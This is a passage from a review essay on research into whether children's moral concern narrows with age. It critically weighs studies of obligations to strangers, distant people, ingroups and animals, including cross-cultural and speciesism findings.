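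The researchers also departed from their preregistered analysis. They replaced the planned analysis of variance with a Bayesian model. That change is easy to defend, because analysis of variance compares averages and is poorly suited to yes-or-no answers. They also divided the children into two age groups instead of treating age as a continuous scale. This could have created a misleading contrast, but they found the same overall pattern when they treated age as continuous. A greater weakness is that they decided to combine the distance results only after the two studies had produced different results for adults. In Study 2 alone, younger children and adults did not differ reliably in how much distance mattered to them.

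The most serious challenge comes from research on adults. In *Deconfounding distance effects in judgments of moral obligation* (2013), Nagel and Waldmann point out that when someone in need is nearby, people also tend to know about the need more directly, share a group with that person, and have a better chance of helping effectively. In five experiments, they separated distance from these factors and found that distance alone had no effect on adults' sense of obligation.

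Marshall and Wilks dealt with some of these factors by varying similarity or group membership separately from distance and by telling participants that the other person could help. They did not control how directly the helper would know about the need, and they concede that participants may have thought helping someone far away was possible but harder. Older children and adults may therefore have said "no" more often for distant people because they thought helping them would be a greater burden or achieve less. Singer himself accepts that the chance of doing good can affect what a person ought to do.

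The distance results support a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests. Between the ages of about 6 and 8, American children become more inclined to excuse strangers from helping people who live far away. They may be learning that distance itself matters, or that it usually brings practical difficulties. Marshall and Wilks suggest that younger children may also have only a vague idea of how far an airplane goes, in which case part of the change is in children's knowledge of geography and not in their moral views. All the participants lived in the United States, so a five-country study of duties to family, friends and strangers is a better guide to the role of culture.

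### When the ingroup behaves badly

As a doctoral student, Wilks studied group loyalty in experiments with Mark Nielsen at the University of Queensland. They put children into groups and then showed each child members of their own group behaving badly.

The University of Queensland's *At what age do kids recognise fairness?* (2017) describes an experiment in which each child joined a red or a yellow group, then watched videos of animal puppets from the two groups being kind or unkind to Sally the Sheep, who belonged to neither. Children aged 7 and 8 who saw their own group behave badly liked it less and no longer wanted to belong to it, but children aged 4 and 5 showed no such change. Wilks suspected that the younger children cared about the bad behaviour but could not yet combine it with everything else they knew about the group. When the children distributed stickers between the groups,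 they divided them as evenly as they could, regardless of how the puppets had behaved.

Other evidence suggests that younger children's loyalty is less rigid than this. *Reducing an in-group bias in preschool children* found that 4- and 5-year-olds had a weaker preference for a member of their own group, and were less willing to share with them, after that person had behaved badly. Kirby, Nielsen and Wilks (2018), in *Children imitate antisocial in-group members*, also found that children aged 4 to 5 and 7 to 8 liked their ingroup less when its members behaved badly. But the children copied their ingroup's way of doing a task whether its members had behaved well or badly.

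*A cross-cultural investigation of children's willingness to imitate prosocial and antisocial groups* (Wilks, Redshaw and colleagues, 2019) compared children in Brisbane with children in Borroloola, a remote Indigenous community in northern Australia. The children watched people perform actions with no obvious practical purpose, which they might take to be a group's custom. In both places, they copied groups that had behaved badly as readily as groups that had behaved well. Children in Borroloola kept copying at far higher rates than children in Brisbane.

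In *(Peer) Group influence on children's prosocial and antisocial behavior*, Misch and Dunham (2021) point out that copying a harmless custom from unkind people differs from copying their unkindness. They describe a further experiment by Wilks, Kirby and Nielsen (2019) in which children could copy the bad behaviour itself. The 4- and 5-year-olds copied their ingroup whether it behaved well or badly. The 7- and 8-year-olds were less likely to copy their ingroup's bad behaviour and tended to follow the outgroup's good example instead. However, the people in the videos said that "everyone" in their group acted this way, so the younger children may have been following a stated rule.

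Misch and Dunham left that statement out. They gave 296 children five stickers each and coloured scarves to mark their group, then showed them videos of members of one group either donating three stickers to children who had none or stealing one from the donation box. When the videos showed adults, their group made no difference. When the videos showed children, 5- and 6-year-olds shared more after seeing their own group share, and shared less or even took stickers after seeing it steal. The 8- and 9-year-olds shared more after seeing children from either group share, and seeing children steal had no effect on them. Few children of any age copied the stealing.

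In *The Whistleblower's Dilemma in Young Children* (2018), Misch, Over and Carpenter found that 5-year-olds reported minor wrongdoing equally often whichever group the culprit belonged to, but were less willing to report severe wrongdoing by a member of their own group. Together with the experiments on copying, this suggests that many children already favour their own group at 5, rather than learning to do so only as their wider concern for strangers declines. By 7 or 8, they are better able to reject a bad example set by a member of their own group.

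## Does the moral circle narrow with age, and is the narrowing learned?

Many scholars have expected children's concern for others to widen as they get better at reasoning. They argue that natural selection favours creatures that help relatives, who share their genes, and partners who are likely to return the favour, so young children should care mostly about family and friends. On this view, children who learn to step back from their own position will see that a stranger's pain is as bad for the stranger as a brother's pain is for him. Marshall and colleagues trace versions of this view to the psychologists Paul Bloom and Karen Wynn, and also cite Lawrence Kohlberg, who held that children and adolescents gradually come to recognise the intrinsic value of every human being.

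Much evidence supports the widening view. Older children donate more stickers to strangers, as they did in the museum study, and are more willing to give up their own resources to correct an inequality that affects someone else. Dahl and Killen (2018), in *A Developmental Perspective on the Origins of Morality*, report that 3- and 4-year-olds give equal amounts to a rich character and a poor one, while 5- and 6-year-olds consider the difference in wealth. When the inequality is between racial groups, 10- and 11-year-olds know more about it than 5- and 6-year-olds and are less likely to perpetuate it. Much of this research records what children do with real resources, which is harder to dismiss than their answers to hypothetical questions.

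### Three kinds of distance

Marshall, Wilks, Caviola and Neldner argued in 2025 that concern also narrows along three lines: between family and strangers, between people nearby and people far away, and between humans and animals. Bloom has worked on both sides of this question. They cite him, among others, for the widening view, and he also co-authored the study of sinking boats and their main study of family and strangers.

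Marshall and colleagues define moral concern as a sense of obligation to help or protect others, and they consider only the judgements of children, mostly aged 5 to 10. This leaves out much of the evidence that the moral circle widens with age, which concerns sharing and fairness. They accept that the pattern might differ under another definition. They give the example of the Titanic, where women and children had priority for the lifeboats at a time when American women could not vote. People can want to protect a group without granting it equal standing. Similarly, a ten-year-old may share more fairly with strangers than a five-year-old does but be less inclined to think that strangers must help one another.

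They set behaviour aside because people often fail to do what they think they should, because it requires a sacrifice or because nobody around them does it. They also find the research on behaviour too mixed for a firm conclusion. They cite nine studies in which children grew more selective with age about whom they helped or shared with, two that suggest the opposite, and three that found selectivity but either found no age trend or did not look for one.

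The three lines of evidence measure different things. Children judge who is obligated to help in the questions about family, strangers and distance. They choose whom they would save in the boat task, and show how much they care in the ring task. Treating the results as one trend is therefore risky.

Much of the evidence is also compatible with Kohlberg's and Singer's accounts. Kohlberg's account extends through adolescence, while most of these studies test only adults and children up to about 10. Singer's claim is chiefly about history, and a society's moral circle can widen over centuries even if each generation of children starts out with broader concern than adults and then moves towards the adult norm.

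### Two readings of the same rings

The picture-sorting study shows how much the answer depends on the measure. Marshall and colleagues cite it as evidence of narrowing because younger children put more animals and fewer people at the centre than older children did, but the original researchers stressed widening.

Both readings use the same placements. Suppose a four-year-old puts a cat in the inner ring and a sick child in the outer ring, which is for things she does not care about at all. At ten, she puts the sick child in the inner ring and the cat in the middle one. Her circle has widened if we count who is inside it, since she now cares at least a little about both, but it has narrowed if we measure how close animals are to the centre.

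The evidence that the moral circle widens with age comes from an unplanned analysis that merged "a lot" with "a little". The evidence that it narrows is that the gap in concern between humans and other life grew with age. But concern clearly fell for only one animal, the cat, and the gap between pets and food animals shrank with age. The study therefore gives modest support to the claim that children increasingly put people first, but little to the idea that they have begun to rank farm animals lower by age 10.

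### Five countries

The main evidence about family and strangers comes from *How development and culture shape intuitions about prosocial obligations* (2022). Marshall, Gollwitzer and colleagues ran two studies with 1,140 participants in total, the first in the United States and the second in five countries. Children aged about 5 to 10 heard about a child who had fallen or was hungry while a parent, friend or stranger stood by, and judged whether that person was obligated to help.

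Younger children in all five countries generally said that everyone was. The older children's answers depended on where they lived:

| Country | Older children's view of friends and strangers |
|---|---|
| United States, Germany | Mostly no longer obligated; only parents are |
| India, Japan | Generally still obligated |
| Uganda | Obligated, and more often than younger children thought |

The American and German results show a real narrowing, not just a growing reluctance to say that anyone must do anything, because the older children still held parents to their duty. Older American children also thought that someone who helped a stranger was nicer than someone who helped a friend, but younger children did not. This fits the pattern, since children who think everyone has to help would give no special credit for helping a stranger.

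The Ugandan result goes the other way, as the children's view started broad and broadened further with age. Marshall and colleagues are correct that no group of children began by excusing bystanders and later came to hold them responsible. But when most young children say "yes", their answers have more room to fall than to rise, so this method detects narrowing more easily than widening.

The strangers weren't very distant either. All the characters had the same ethnicity and presumably lived in the same community, and Marshall and Gollwitzer suggest that participants may have seen the strangers as part of their own cultural group. That could explain why participants in the more collectivist countries (Japan, India and Uganda) described broader duties, even though collectivism stresses obligations to one's group rather than to outsiders. The samples also differed in wealth and Westernisation,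 so the study can't show that collectivism made the difference.

Most of the other research on narrowing comes from Western countries. The five-country study included three non-Western samples, which did not show the clear narrowing found in the United States and Germany.

### From learned speciesism to learned kindness

Wilks and her colleagues first applied the idea of social learning to animals in their 2021 paper on the sinking boats, where they suggested that strong speciesism is an ideology people acquire from their society. According to the Association for Psychological Science, they thought it might be less pervasive where vegetarianism is more common and teenagers have more direct, positive contact with animals, and might appear earlier where children see people using animals, as on farms. The later studies in Poland and Spain don't test these predictions well, since Caviola and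 colleagues regard those countries and the United States as culturally similar.

In an interview for Sentience Institute's *Matti Wilks on human-animal interaction and moral circle expansion* (2023), Wilks called social learning "our most dominant theory" but stressed that the research was at an early stage. She argued mainly from timing. Children show a strong bias towards even arbitrary groups at about 4, and at 4 or 5 they understand that other people can hold false beliefs. But a strong preference for humans over animals has still not appeared at 10, by which time children have had years to learn from others.

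The age at which the moral circle narrows is weak evidence of whether the narrowing is learned. Some untaught changes, such as puberty, come late, and a four-year-old has already had plenty of time to learn from her parents. The interviewer raised the second point, asking why children would not pick up speciesism much earlier. Wilks replied that she did not think social learning was the whole explanation. Adults may give small children blanket rules, such as "help others", and children may discover only later that helping requires sacrifice and that meat comes from animals.

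By 2025 this suggestion had become part of the theory. Marshall and colleagues propose that young children may have broad moral circles because adults encourage it. Parents and teachers often tell children to be kind to everyone, perhaps because young children struggle to weigh several considerations at once. Older children then encounter narrower norms, including individualism and putting human interests first, and may absorb them from body language as well as speech. The researchers describe their evidence about what parents and teachers say as anecdotal.

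If that is right, a five-year-old's broad concern is no better evidence of untaught human nature than an adult's narrow concern. The researchers write in their conclusion about harnessing our instincts to care about distant others, but this is in tension with their first explanation for those apparent instincts, which is that adults instil them. They do say that strong claims about where the moral circle begins would require more work with infants.

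Infant research does not settle the question. Babies of 6 and 10 months prefer to reach for a puppet that helped another over one that got in its way. Some researchers take this as evidence of an early moral core, while others see a social preference that falls short of moral judgement (Forbes, Kaufman and Killen, 2024, *Development of Moral Cognition*). Dahl and Killen favour the second interpretation, pointing out that infants help unreliably, even when helping takes almost no effort, and sometimes hit people for no apparent reason.

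Dahl and Killen also reject the choice between innate and learned morality. They think children interpret what happens around them and sometimes challenge the norms they meet. Marshall and Gollwitzer allow for this possibility too, suggesting that adults may teach children local values or that children may work out their own view by watching how people treat one another. Either process could explain the differences between countries.

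Those differences are still the best evidence that something in children's surroundings affects how they judge, because children of the same ages had different views. But a theory that adults teach 5-year-olds a wide moral circle and 10-year-olds a narrower one could explain almost any result, including Uganda's. A proper test would measure what individual children hear adults say and see them do, then check whether this predicts how the children's judgements change.

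### Costs and concepts

Marshall and colleagues offer two other explanations. Children may come to realise that time and money are limited, so helping one person can mean failing another. They may also come to understand ideas such as friendship and distance more fully. A six-year-old may know that a faraway place takes longer to reach without appreciating how hard it is to help someone on the other side of the planet.

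Both explanations fit the questions about strangers and distance better than the choice between humans and animals. In the boat questions, the trade-off is explicit and the child gives up nothing, so it is hard to see how failing to understand the downsides of helping would lead a child to save the dog. The children in that study also did not think dogs were cleverer or more sensitive than the adults thought they were.

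The five-country results are also hard to explain by maturation alone. Children in Japan and Uganda presumably learn that resources are limited and that friends differ from strangers, yet they did not come to excuse strangers as American and German children did. Perhaps these lessons affect children's judgments only where the culture accepts the burden of helping as a good excuse, in which case maturation and culture both contribute.

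Research on actual helping suggests that children everywhere develop some selectivity. In *Children from six cultures reliably help their peers*, Zeidler, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) observed 336 children aged 4 to 9 in Germany, Namibia, Kenya, Bolivia and Argentina. Each child watched a partner of the same age play a marble game. Sometimes the marbles spilled, and the partner could easily pick them up alone. At other times a box would not open, and the partner needed help from the child, who knew how it worked.

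Children helped with the box about as often at 9 as at 4, but help with the marbles fell by 20 to 27 percentage points in each of the six societies. Older children seem to have reserved their help for partners who needed it. This could explain part of the decline in Marshall and Wilks's distance study, which left the need vague. It fits the five-country study less well, because a child who has fallen or is hungry plainly needs help. Zeidler and colleagues studied help between peers in the same place, so their results do not show whether children become less willing to help distant people.

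### Learning that some animals are food

If children learn to value animals less, eating meat is a likely reason. McGuire, Palmer and Faber (2022), in *The Development of Speciesism*, surveyed 479 people in the United Kingdom. Among other tasks, participants classified a picture of a pig, cow or chicken as food, pet or object, and rated how well humans should treat various animals.

| | Aged 9–12 | Aged 18–21 | Aged 29–59 |
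|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted the farm animal as food, among those choosing food or pet | 51% | 67% | 80% |
| How well humans should treat pigs (1 to 5) | 4.49 | 3.97 | 4.17 |
| How well humans should treat dogs (1 to 5) | 4.64 | 4.60 | 4.58 |
| How well humans should treat other humans (1 to 5) | 4.47 | 4.62 | 4.58 |
| How okay it is to eat animals (1 to 6) | 3.35 | 4.21 | 4.06 |
| Speciesism score (1 to 7) | 2.03 | 2.56 | 2.42 |

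The adults' standards were lower for pigs but not for dogs. Learning which animals a society eats might produce that pattern, but a general loss of interest in animals would not. Both adult groups also scored higher than the children on a speciesism questionnaire, which the team had reworded so that children could follow it.

In *How Children and Adults Value Different Animal Lives*, Henseler Kozachenko and Piazza (2021) asked 241 English children and 152 adults to imagine that 19 creatures, including a human, were dying of a disease, and to decide the order in which to give them medicine. Children aged about 6 to 8 typically put the dog first, while older children and adults put the human first. With age, people also began to consider how good an animal would taste, but they ranked the tastier animals *higher*. The list included worms, spiders and jellyfish, so this doesn't mean that people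 value pigs above dogs. But it suggests that people can see an animal as food without giving it the lowest moral priority.

Adults may also have a motive for giving less moral weight to the animals they eat. Faunalytics' *Meat Consumption, Moral Reasoning, And Age* summarises an experiment about chickens and the kākāpō, a bird native to New Zealand. Adults thought it worse to kill and eat an intelligent kākāpō than an unintelligent one, but a chicken's intelligence made no difference to them. In a second study, adults expected someone who loves hamburgers to feel bad on learning that cows are clever, but the same information did not change their own view of eating hamburgers.

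Marshall and colleagues cite the bird experiment as showing that children are less likely than adults to ignore the intelligence of food animals. Faunalytics reports that children disregarded intelligence for both birds. Caviola and colleagues say that children, but not adults, used intelligence differently for different kinds of animal. Because these accounts conflict, the experiment is poor evidence about how children use information on intelligence.

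The change in attitudes to meat seems to come around the start of adolescence. Marshall and colleagues cite McGuire, Palmer and Faber for a comparison with adolescents, but the pandemic lockdown prevented that team from recruiting its planned teenage sample. A later German survey of 507 people provides some of the missing comparison. According to Faunalytics' *More Evidence That Children Think Differently Than Adults About Animals*, 36% of children aged 8 to 11 thought eating meat was not okay and 13% thought it was okay. Among those aged 12 to 18, the figures were 19% and 36%. Many in both groups were ambivalent. About the same share of each group were omnivores (84% and 82%), so a change in diet can't explain the shift.

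*Values Over Virtues* (December 2025) addresses how children come to eat some animals while still caring about others. It links this to children seeing how important food is in their culture, a more specific proposal than social learning in general. However, Wilks told the Sentience Institute that some children in meat-eating families decide to stop eating meat without any vegetarian to copy, sometimes against their parents' wishes.

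### Moral concern or a rule about helping?

A different objection comes from social domain theory, an influential account of moral development that distinguishes moral rules from conventions. As Dahl and Killen explain, most children think it would be wrong to hurt someone even if a parent or teacher allowed it, but they accept that authorities can change a dress code. A young child who says that a stranger has to help may be expressing concern for the person in need, or repeating a rule that adults have taught. If the child is repeating a rule, such answers may become less common with age because children defer less to adults.

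Marshall and colleagues concede that some of the studies do not separate answers based on moral concern from answers based on convention. They reply that what matters most is that children are extending moral concern, whatever their precise reasoning. That assumes the point in dispute, since an answer based purely on convention would not express moral concern in the sense relevant to the objection.

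The reasons children give are a better reply. In one American study, children aged 3 to 5 explained the duty to help with statements like "She needs help". In another study, children who thought it worse to hurt an animal than a child cited the animal's vulnerability. German children objected to eating meat by saying "You don't want to be eaten either", whereas adults were more likely to call meat-eating natural. *Age-related differences in reasoning about the acceptability of eating animals* (McGuire, Fry and colleagues, 2022) classified such reasons. According to Faunalytics' *Meat Justifications Based On Age*, it counted animal welfare and rights as moral grounds and most of the stock defences of meat-eating as conventional ones. By that classification, convention influences adults' views of animals more than it influences children's.

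The question is more open for strangers, because children hear so often that they should help. Researchers could ask children whether a passer-by would still have to help if a teacher had said that nobody needed to. The study of the Zazes and the Flurps included a similar question about teasing when the rules allowed it.
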